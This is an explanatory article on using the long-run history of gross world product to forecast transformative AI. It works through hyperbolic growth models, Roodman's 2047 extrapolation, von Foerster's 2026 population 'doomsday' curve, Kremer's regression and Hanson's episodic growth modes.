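# Accelerating economic growth and the timing of transformative AI

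## What is the argument from growth history to AI timelines?

The argument from growth history is an attempt to forecast when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive from the long-run record of the world economy. Over the past twelve thousand years, the economy has generally grown faster as it has become larger. Some forecasters infer that growth will probably speed up again, perhaps within decades, and that AI is the most likely cause. Critics reply that the ancient data are too unreliable, or the pattern too irregular, to support such a forecast.

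Researchers have fitted curves to this record since 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot did so for world population. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic theory to explain the pattern. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, did the most to link the pattern to AI. Its staff wanted to know how much to prioritise the risks of advanced AI. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a statistical model to the history of world output. His colleague Tom Davidson later compared that model with other ways of extrapolating growth.

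Roodman calls his forecast an outside view, meaning one based on similar cases or long trends rather than the details of the case at hand. An inside view of AI would start from chips, algorithms and what current systems can do. Growth history uses none of that, and much of its appeal is that the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of current AI. But the evidence is coarse, because the data points are centuries apart for most of the record and the question is about decades.

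### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. It equals population multiplied by average income, which is how Roodman calculates his earliest figures. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplies four million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, to get $1.6 billion. By 2019, there were about 7.6 billion people with an average income of nearly $9,700, and GWP was $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much.

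The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year. The doubling time is how long GWP takes to double if that rate holds. A handy approximation is 70 divided by the percentage, so 3% growth means a doubling in about 23 years. Roodman's series implies these averages:

| Period | GWP at end of period (1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
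| 10,000–5000 BCE | $2.0 billion | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | $78 billion | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 CE | $120 billion | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | $274 billion | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | $741 billion | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | $2.8 trillion | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913–2000 | $36.8 trillion | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 2000–2019 | $73.6 trillion | 3.7% | 19 years |

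The early rows involve much guesswork, but hardly anyone disputes that growth is far faster now than it was before 1700. However, growth dipped in the first millennium CE, and averages over long periods hide a more recent slowdown. GWP doubled in 15 years between 1950 and 1965, but took 19 years to double after 2000. *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-run trend. Current growth is roughly 3%. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

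### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so that each doubling takes equally long. No single exponential curve can fit the table, because the doubling times fall from thousands of years to about twenty. Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises as a power of size. One equation covers both cases:

g = s · y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is output (GWP in this case) and s is a constant. The scale exponent, B, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate stays the same as the economy grows, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which means that doubling the economy raises the growth rate by a little under half, for instance from 3% to 4.4%.

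Any value of B above 0 has a strange consequence. A larger economy grows faster, which makes it larger sooner, which makes it grow faster again, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. To see when, it helps to look at 1/g, sometimes called the growth time. At 3% growth this is 33 years. The equation implies that the growth rate rises at a percentage rate of B times g, and from this it follows that the growth time shrinks by B years with every year that passes. It therefore hits zero after

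time left = 1/(B · g)

At 3% growth the time left is 33 years if B is 1, and about 61 years if B is 0.55. (Roodman's fitted model gives an earlier median date, 2047, because actual growth has lately run below his fitted curve.)

Doubling times show the same thing. With B at 1 and growth at 3%, the next doubling takes about 17 years, then 8, then 4, and the infinite series adds up to 33 years. With B at 0.55, the doublings shorten more slowly, taking 19 years, then 13, then 9, and the series adds up to 61 years. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) uses world population to illustrate the case where B is 1. It gives the growth time as 300 years three centuries ago, 200 years two centuries ago, and so on.

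The formula can be checked against estimates from AI Impacts, which use a different data series, compiled by the economist Bradford DeLong. They put the scale exponent between 0.5 and 0.75, and the infinity about 200 years after the economy reaches 1% growth, which is what the formula gives for an exponent of 0.5. The formula is also sensitive to the growth rate used. If growth slowed to 2%, the 33 years would become 50.

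Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be superexponential without being hyperbolic, although writers on growth history often use "superexponential" to mean hyperbolic. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size, size eventually exceeds any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. So a record of accelerating growth does not by itself show that the underlying curve will do so.

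### Why the infinity is not a prediction

Ord, who writes about AI systems that improve AI, doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. Modellers expect the equation to stop matching reality before the critical date. Exponential curves, too, often describe only the early part of a process that later levels off. A hyperbola can still be a good model if it fits a wide range of sizes before it fails.

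Roodman suggests several reasons why the equation would fail. It treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads instantly. This approximation may be good enough when growth is 1% a year, but probably not when it is 1% an hour. The equation also leaves out how people would change their saving and investment as the world changed, and the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When he added exhaustible natural resources to a simulated economy, output took off and then collapsed to zero. He interprets the infinity in the equation as a sign of the economy's direction and of its tendency toward instability, which could mean a crash as well as a boom.

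A forecast does not need the infinity. If growth starts at 3% a year, the formula implies that it will reach 30% when nine-tenths of the time left has gone, whatever the value of B. That would take 30 years with B at 1, by which time the economy would be about 10 times its present size. With B at 0.55, it would take about 55 years and the economy would be about 66 times its present size. Both increases are enormous but finite, so one can sensibly ask how likely they are.

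### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) gives examples of what would probably qualify. One is AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Another is AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale.

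Defining transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution sets a high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. The bar is also vague because, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, it is far from obvious what an advance in AI would have to bring about for the comparison to hold.

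Explosive growth means GWP growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the economy would double every two to three years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates the pace with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from 1880 to 1950 but would have taken only seven years. Economists disagree widely about whether AI could cause such growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, compare the 30% scenario with the view of Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years.

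Transformative AI and explosive growth could each occur without the other. Transformative AI is defined by how much it changes the world, while explosive growth is defined by the growth rate and could in principle have any cause. Karnofsky counts AI-based surveillance or weapons as transformative if they changed the world enough, and these need not raise growth at all. The Industrial Revolution also changed the world without bringing growth anywhere near 30%. In Roodman's series, growth between 1820 and 1913 was four to five times the rate of the previous three centuries, and the same multiple of today's 3% would be roughly 14%. AI might also arrive some years before it had its full effect on growth.

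Some authors define transformative AI by its effect on growth. Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, uses the term for AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year. The choice of definition affects how tightly evidence about growth constrains a forecast about AI.

### The argument, forwards and in reverse

The argument has four steps:

1. Over the long run, the growth of GWP has accelerated.
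2. The acceleration, which stalled in the 20th century, is likely to resume, and within decades.
3. If it does resume, AI is the most plausible cause.
4. So transformative AI is likelier to come soon than recent decades of steady growth, taken alone, would suggest.

The case for resumption within decades (step 2) relies on how the pace of acceleration has changed. Davidson (2021) observes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Continuing this pattern would bring growth to 30% within a few decades. The claim about AI (step 3) needs separate support, because data on ancient populations and incomes don't bear on computers. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another economic explosion. This is a judgement about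 technology, which one can accept or reject without disputing the growth curve.

The chance of an AI-driven acceleration by some date is the chance of an acceleration from any cause by that date, multiplied by the chance that AI would be the cause. If, for illustration, these are 40% and 75%, the product is 30%. If an acceleration of that size counts as transformative, the chance of transformative AI by that date is then at least 30%. It could be higher, since AI might transform the world without speeding up growth.

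The argument also works in reverse. If transformative AI would probably cause a great acceleration, and a great acceleration is very unlikely this century, then transformative AI this century is unlikely too. Davidson set out to learn whether economics gave strong reasons to reject estimates as high as Cotra's, which put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Output per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. If that record justified a confident forecast of 3% GWP growth until 2100, the forecast would rule out explosive growth, and with it transformative AI in Cotra's sense.

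The definition of transformative AI matters here. Suppose explosive growth by 2100 has a 5% chance, and transformative AI, if developed by then, would have a 50% chance of producing it by that date. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 can then be no more than 10%. On Cotra's definition, transformative AI would almost automatically bring explosive growth, so the ceiling would drop to about 5%.

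Growth history can be used to raise a forecast for AI, which requires showing that renewed acceleration is fairly likely. It can also be used to defend a forecast that rests on other grounds, which takes much less evidence because renewed acceleration only has to seem not absurd. Karnofsky uses it in this more modest way. He thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss a third epochal transition as unprecedented when there have been two in about ten thousand years, one of them in the last three hundred.

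### Three readings of the record

How strongly history supports expecting another acceleration depends on how growth accelerated in the past. The hyperbolic growth hypothesis is that one accelerating trend ran from early farming to the 20th century. Its strict version, which Ben Garfinkel examined in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), sets B at 1, while the broad version only needs B to be above 0. The episodic hypothesis, as in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), is that growth was roughly steady within eras, jumped between them, and may jump again. The one-off transition hypothesis, which Garfinkel contrasts with the hyperbolic one, is that the Industrial Revolution was a single change from slow to fast growth, not part of a longer trend.

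All three readings are compatible with growth being faster now than it was in antiquity. They disagree about whether the speed-up began long before the Industrial Revolution and whether such speed-ups tend to recur. Evidence from before the Industrial Revolution bears on the first disagreement, and therefore on how step 1 should be understood. Most of the other open questions concern step 2: what date an extrapolated curve gives, how strongly each reading predicts more acceleration, whether growth theory supplies a reason to expect it, and how much simplicity should count when the data are inconclusive. Step 3 concerns whether AI would restart the acceleration. The size of the change in step 4 also depends on how much weight growth history deserves relative to more direct evidence about AI.

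## What date does the long-run trend give when it is extrapolated?

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extrapolated the growth of world population using a formula that makes population infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The formula was a hyperbola, fitted to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 by least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared error. Their scale exponent, B, was 1.01, which means the growth rate of population had risen almost exactly in proportion to population itself.

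The fit gave a date of 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. International Business Times UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) notes that this falls on 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. Naming the exact day was a joke, but the curve was based on a serious idea. Animals compete for food as their numbers grow, whereas people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster.

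The three also argued that the date was stable. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compared these predictions with their own 1960 estimate rather than an observed event.

### What population did instead

The date has passed. The formula gave more than 25 billion people by 2020, but the United Nations estimates that there were about 8.2 billion in 2024. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at 2.1% a year on Roodman's figures, and has since halved. The UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

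The forecast did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind its curve only around 1993, according to International Business Times UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

The growth rate had fallen below the forecast much earlier. On the 1960 curve, the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite, which gives 1.9% for 1975. The actual rate by then was about 1.8% and falling. Population stayed above the curve for almost two more decades only because it had grown unusually fast before. Anyone who checked the forecast only against population size would have trusted it long after growth had stopped accelerating.

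The population data are also compatible with a wide range of other dates. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses figures up to 2023 and finds a hyperbolic phase that began around 1700 and extrapolates to 2030. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the 1960 curve, suggests that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well by eye if the exponent B is about 0.85 instead of 1.01. A lower exponent makes the curve bend more gently, so the same data can fit a later date.

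### Kremer's regression

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, studied growth rates rather than population levels. His series starts in one million BCE and has 37 intervals, some lasting hundreds of thousands of years and others only ten. He compared the average growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. Every extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, whereas under exponential growth the two would be unrelated. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as it should if B is 1.

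Kremer then estimated the exponent instead of assuming it. Using all the data, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. (If a model is right, the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.) Using only the data up to 1960, before population growth slowed, he got 1.22. For both estimates he gave long intervals more weight, because shocks tend to average out over centuries. With equal weights, he got 1.43 from all the data and 0.91 from the data up to 1960. Dropping the last two observations therefore raised the exponent when long intervals had more weight and lowered it when all intervals had equal weight. Kremer advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt".

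He did not extrapolate to a date. In his theory more people produce more ideas, but birth rates fall once incomes are high enough, so he expected the acceleration of population to end. His regression does imply a date, though. At half a percentage point of growth per billion people, the 1990 population of 5.3 billion should have been growing by about 2.7% a year. With B at 1, the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, or 37 years, which gives 2027, almost exactly von Foerster's answer. But population actually grew by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, and starting from that rate gives 2045. The same gap between fitted and actual growth matters a great deal for GWP.

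Kremer also tested whether the relationship had broken down in 1970, and his preferred, weighted regression showed little sign that it had. He still thought the slowdown was different from earlier ones, because rising incomes had caused it rather than war, disease or tyranny. The population figures since then support his view. With so few data points, a statistical test can easily miss a lasting change.

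### Why shocks must feed into later growth

Kremer's method treats each interval's growth as the value on the curve plus an independent error. Roodman objects that this is inconsistent if growth depends on size. Suppose a plague cuts output by a tenth. If growth is exponential, output stays a tenth below where it would have been but grows at the same rate. If growth is hyperbolic, the smaller economy also grows more slowly, so it keeps falling further behind. With B at 0.55, losing a tenth of output lengthens the time left before the explosion by about 6%, which is 300 years for an economy 5,000 years from that point.

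Good luck compounds in the same way, so over long intervals a few possible histories run far ahead of the rest. A model with normally distributed errors will understate how often this happens. It also can't treat long and short intervals consistently, because the error over a long interval should result from compounding the errors over many short ones. This matters for Roodman's series, which has gaps of 5,000 years at one end and nine at the other. Kremer acknowledged in footnotes that a fully random version of his model would behave differently.

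### Roodman's model

Roodman posted his 2020 paper to a preprint archive in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. He borrowed his method from the mathematics of option pricing, where random shocks arrive continuously and each one changes the starting point for the next. Put informally, the equation is:

growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. The model has four parameters:

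- s sets the overall speed of growth, and reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive the investment is.
- B is the scale exponent, as before.
- δ is a constant gain or loss that does not depend on size, such as the wearing out of capital or the forgetting of ideas. Roodman's estimate is a loss of about 0.003% a year, which is hard to distinguish from zero.
- σ sets the size of the random shocks. Their typical effect on the growth rate increases with GWP, in proportion to Y^(B/2).

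Roodman gives the shocks their unusual form because it yields an exact formula for the probability of any later level of GWP, given today's level and the number of years between. For each pair of neighbouring data points, he calculates how probable the later one was given the earlier one, then combines these probabilities across all 35 pairs. The best estimates are the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. The ancient figures count for about a third as much as modern ones because they are so uncertain.

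To check his method, Roodman simulated economies in which he knew the true value of B and tried to recover it. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. His method is therefore more precise if his model is correct, but this check doesn't test the model itself.

His preferred estimate of B from the real data is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A purely exponential version of the model fits far worse. In a sample of twenty runs of the fitted model from 10,000 BCE, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. When he starts the model from GWP in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, and the chance that an explosion never comes is about 1 in 10^69.

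Roodman gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047, which describes how precisely the data determine the median. His formula can also be used to work out how much the date varies between simulated futures. With the parameters held at their best estimates, growth explodes between about 2039 and 2059 in 90% of them. That range may seem oddly narrow for a forecast based on twelve thousand years of patchy data. It is narrow because all these figures assume the equation is right. As Roodman points out, they leave out any uncertainty about the model's structure.

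Estimates of B vary widely. Von Foerster's curve had a B of 1.01, with a standard error of about 0.01. Kremer's main estimate was 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Roodman's is 0.55, about nine standard errors below 1. Using GWP instead of population doesn't explain the difference, since Roodman gets 0.56 for population. The difference comes mostly from method, and the standard errors are a poor guide to how much a change of method can change the answer.

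### How the date moves with the data

Roodman refitted the model to several versions of the record:

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
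| Preferred data, with ancient GWP much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, with ancient GWP much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

Roodman prefers one figure per decade because annual growth contains short-term swings that soon reverse, and these reversals would count as evidence against acceleration in the model. This argument is reasonable, but the choice moves the date by 26 years in the series that starts in 10,000 BCE. He calls his preference for the 2047 version mild.

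Roodman leaves out the period before 10,000 BCE partly because those figures are so speculative and partly because language may have changed how growth works. When the model is fitted to all the observations, including the earlier ones, it gives an economy starting in one million BCE a 98% chance of never taking off. Either humanity was extremely lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, and Roodman thinks the second is surely true.

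Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the date. Roodman tested this by multiplying the earliest figures by about 0.4 in one run and 2.7 in another, with smaller adjustments for later periods and almost none for today. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Uncertainty about GWP in 5000 BCE is therefore not enough reason to dismiss 2047. Better ancient data might still show that a single equation is the wrong way to describe history.

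The year the series ends affects the projected date more. When Roodman stopped the preferred series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, so the projected explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. A version that ended in 2000 and used Bradford DeLong's estimates of past GWP gave 2022, which has already passed.

Population gives almost the same exponent as GWP but a date 128 years later, 2175. The date is later because the population curve reflects the slowdown in growth since the 1960s and the GWP curve, as the next two sections show, does not. By the formula for the time left, an explosion 156 years after 2019, with B at 0.56, implies that population on the fitted curve was growing by a little over 1.1% a year, close to the actual rate of about 1.1%. Even 2175 looks unlikely if population peaks this century, as the UN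 expects.

For income per person, the model fits poorly. Started in 10,000 BCE, its median path explodes before 6600 BCE.

### How well the model fits

If the model were right, the actual figures would be scattered evenly across the distributions it gives for them, with about a tenth falling in the lowest tenth. They would also be independent, so a high result would not help predict whether the next would be high or low. The preferred version passes a test for even scatter, though Roodman suspects this is only because there are too few observations for the test to detect a problem. It fails the test for independence, and the versions with annual data fail both.

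The model's failures come from two periods. Roodman refitted the model at each date using only the data from before it. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier fast growth. Three such results in a row strongly suggest that growth in the 19th century departed from the earlier pattern. Since 1990, GWP has been at a low percentile at every date tested.

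One can see the recent shortfall by putting Roodman's estimates of s and B into the equation and comparing the answer with his data. This is a rough comparison that leaves out the shocks:

| Period | Growth on the fitted curve at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
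| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Economic growth was far above the curve in the 1960s and has been below it since about 1980. The gap has mostly widened, because the curve rises as the economy gets larger while actual growth has stayed between 3% and 4%. Something similar happened with von Foerster's population forecast, where population growth dropped below the curve long before total population did.

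The size of the shocks is probably part of the reason the model can miss by this much and still pass one of its tests. Roodman's estimates imply that, at the GWP of 2019, annual growth has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. But in his own data, annual growth stayed between −1% and 8% from 1950 to 2019. Roodman acknowledges that the form of the shocks, which he chose to keep the mathematics manageable, may misrepresent how random history has been. Shocks this large make decades of slow growth look like moderately bad luck. If the shocks were realistic, growth of 3.6% when the curve gives 6% or more would be strong evidence against the model.

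### 2047 or 2080?

The calculation below uses the earlier formula for the time left, 1/(B · g), to estimate roughly how much the date depends on returning to the curve. It is not Roodman's own, and it ignores random shocks and depreciation.

An explosion in 2047 is 28 years after 2019. With B at 0.55, the growth rate in 2019 must then have been

g = 1/(0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5% a year

Actual growth was 2.9% in 2019 and averaged 3.6% over the previous nine years, so the curve was growing about twice as fast as the economy. Putting Roodman's estimates directly into his equation gives about 7% growth, which is close enough to confirm this. If growth starts at 3% instead, the curve reaches infinity after the 61 years calculated earlier, in about 2080. In either case, explosive growth would begin about six years before the curve reaches infinity, so around 2041 or 2074.

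The date is early because growth in Roodman's model depends only on the current size of the economy, not on how fast it grew last year or over the last forty years. Slow growth affects the forecast by leaving GWP smaller and by slightly changing the fitted parameters. But the forecast still has growth returning immediately to the rate the model gives for an economy of that size, which in 2019 was more than double the actual rate.

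Since 2019, the economy has grown more slowly than the curve predicts. On the path to an explosion in 2047, it would be about 69% larger in 2026 than it was in 2019. At 3% a year, roughly its actual growth rate, it would be only 23% larger. Restarting the same curve from that smaller economy moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2051. Refitting the curve to the new data would probably delay it further.

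Whether 2047 or 2080 is the better extrapolation depends on how one explains the slowdown. If it is a run of bad luck, the economy should return to the curve, and 2047 is about right. If something has permanently lowered the speed of growth but left the exponent unchanged, 2080 is the better figure. If growth no longer rises with the size of the economy at all, the trend gives no date. Even the 2080 figure assumes that growth starts to accelerate now, after roughly half a century in which it has not, so it is not a cautious lower bound on what history implies.

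We can't tell from the curve which of these is right. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that it is hard to know whether the present one is permanent or a pause of a century or so. The fall in population growth is an obvious reason to think something has changed, but we need growth theory to judge whether it should end the acceleration of output.

### What Roodman takes from the infinity

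Roodman does not offer 2047 as a prediction. He calls his model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but jokes that this is worth little. He wanted to challenge a more conventional forecast, that global growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. He considers that forecast reasonable but thinks it underestimates how unstable the economy has been over the long run.

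Roodman also reads the infinity as a sign of instability in either direction. He cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that an infinite output from a model is a sign of a coming change of regime, in which some neglected factor takes over. The model does not show what that factor is or which way the change will go. Roodman's conclusion is therefore more modest than his median date and easier to defend. It is a reason to take a wider range of growth rates seriously, including very high ones, but not to favour the 2040s over any other decade.

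## Which readings of history predict more acceleration strongly, and which weakly?

The hyperbolic hypothesis gives dates such as 2047 and 2080, while the other readings of history give vaguer dates or none. A reading predicts acceleration strongly if it gives a high probability to a specific rise in growth by a specific time, and weakly if it only makes a rise possible or spreads the probability over many centuries. Strong predictions change a forecast more, but they are also easier to refute.

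### The hyperbolic hypothesis

If the hyperbolic trend still holds, growth will almost certainly accelerate, and it will pass 30% a year before the trend fails. The timing depends on B. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 puts explosive growth in the 2040s, or in the 2070s if growth starts from today's rate. But the broad version of the hypothesis only requires B to be above 0. With B at 0.2 and growth at 3%, the trend would take 1/(0.2 × 0.03), or 167 years, to reach infinite output, and growth would reach 30% only in the 2170s. So the broad version strongly predicts acceleration, but it is compatible with no explosive growth this century.

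The hypothesis also predicts a gradual approach, so the lack of acceleration in the past half-century is evidence against it. If the trend has merely paused, the prediction of more acceleration is strong only if there is a good reason to expect the trend to resume.

In his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman uses his model in a more limited way. He points out that giving it even a little weight alongside a conventional forecast of slow growth makes the expected value of future output infinite. This doesn't make extreme growth likely by any particular date, since the expected value would still be infinite if the hyperbolic hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

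### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides history into a few eras of exponential growth, which he calls modes. He took Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence. This gave him 54 data points going back to two million BCE.

He fitted two versions of the model. In the simple version, each mode is a separate exponential curve, and total output is the sum of the curves. A fast-growing curve that starts very small makes no visible difference for a long time and then takes over. In the version he prefers, an old mode x and a new mode y combine as

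output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

A higher power a makes the change more abrupt, and a value near 0 makes it very slow. If a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time (preferred version) | Doublings of output (preferred) | Doubling time (simple version) | Doublings of output (simple) |
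|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | 230,000 years | 8.7 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | 860 years | 7.5 |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | – | – | 58 years | 3.2 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 | 15 years | more than 6.3 |

The simple version needs the unnamed mode because a plain sum can't reproduce a transition as slow as the Industrial Revolution. In the preferred version, that transition is so slow that industry doesn't become the larger part of the economy until 2020.

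Hanson projects the next mode by assuming it will resemble the earlier ones in how many times output doubles before it arrives and how much the doubling time then shrinks. As an extra case, he includes the growth of animal brains before humans, when maximum brain size doubled about 16 times, once every 34 million years.

The second assumption gives the new growth rate. In the preferred version, the doubling time shrank by a factor of about 150 to 240 at each of the three transitions. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simple version gives four possible doubling times, ranging from about 0.05 years (under three weeks) to four years. Doubling every four years means growing 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but falls short of explosive growth.

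The first assumption gives the dates, which are much less consistent. The simple version gives 1963, 2032 and 2066, plus 2162 from the brain-size comparison. The preferred version gives 1976, 1996 and 2072. When Hanson counts the doublings of each mode's own curve instead of total output, he gets 2067, 2075 and 2120. Three of these ten dates had passed before he wrote, five fall between 2032 and 2075, and two are later. All ten come from the same two or three transitions, so the dates that cluster do not independently confirm each other.

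Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple version projected that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version projected 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his timing estimates are less reliable than his growth-rate estimates. The test somewhat overstates the simple version's predictive accuracy, because he chose its form knowing how the 20th century had turned out.

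The preferred version also has growth climbing during this century towards nearly 12% a year, the rate implied by a doubling time of 6.3 years. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay about Hanson's model, observes that the slowdown since the 1960s is therefore as hard to reconcile with that model as with the hyperbolic hypothesis. The forecast of two-week doublings starts from the same 6.3-year doubling time.

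Hanson's forecasts have changed over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000 he had extended the period to a century and shortened the doubling time to days or weeks, though in the abstract of the final version he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" this. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he forecast that within about a century the economy would switch, over no more than five years, to doubling every month or faster.

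An episodic jump would give little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a transition that becomes noticeable in 2041, growth that year is about 3.2% instead of the usual 3%. Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. We would see steady growth today whether or not such a jump were coming soon. Under the hyperbolic hypothesis, by contrast, the growth rate should already be rising.

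### Does the model give a reason for another jump?

Roodman mainly objects that Hanson's model has no law of motion, a rule for how the economy's present state determines what it does next. Roodman's own equation is such a rule because the size of the economy sets its growth rate, whereas Hanson's curves are functions of time. Roodman notes that, taken literally, these curves imply that the growth behind the Industrial Revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at a level too small to detect. He adds that one could derive a sum of exponentials like Hanson's from differential equations, but Hanson does not base his argument on them.

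This matters for the forecast because the fitted curves don't imply that another growth mode exists. Hanson predicts the next mode by analogy with earlier transitions. He suggests that a new way of growing might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy might make more attempts to discover one. In either case, the next jump would depend on the size of the economy, but we wouldn't know what size is enough.

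If the analogy holds, the episodic hypothesis has much the same long-run implications as the hyperbolic one. In the preferred version, output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. For farming, the figures are 7.6 and 7.2. Dividing growth-rate doublings by output doublings gives an average scale exponent of about 0.9. If every later mode were also more than a hundred times faster than the last and lasted for a similar number of doublings, all the modes together would take a finite time, as hyperbolic growth does. Roodman makes this point about a cascade of revolutions. Hanson projects only one more mode, and expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of it.

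The weakest part of Hanson's projection is its analogy with past growth modes. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern in their timing or speed. He still considers the projection a reasonable best guess, and he thinks it is close enough to Roodman's that his own argument would be only slightly weaker if history turned out to be episodic.

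Other episodic readings don't assume the regularities that Hanson's does. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth is that each era was a hard-to-describe mess, with a rough upper limit on how fast an economy could grow. On that view, the limit has risen twice and might rise again, but history gives no typical number of doublings between rises and no typical size for a rise. The episodic hypothesis therefore predicts acceleration weakly unless it is combined with Hanson's extra assumptions, which make the prediction strong.

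### The one-off transition and the S-curve

According to the one-off transition hypothesis, the way economies grow changed around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel mentions the removal of a barrier, a tipping point and a new feedback loop as possibilities. Once the change was complete, growth settled at a higher rate. This suggests that growth this century will stay near today's rate, or slow as population growth falls.

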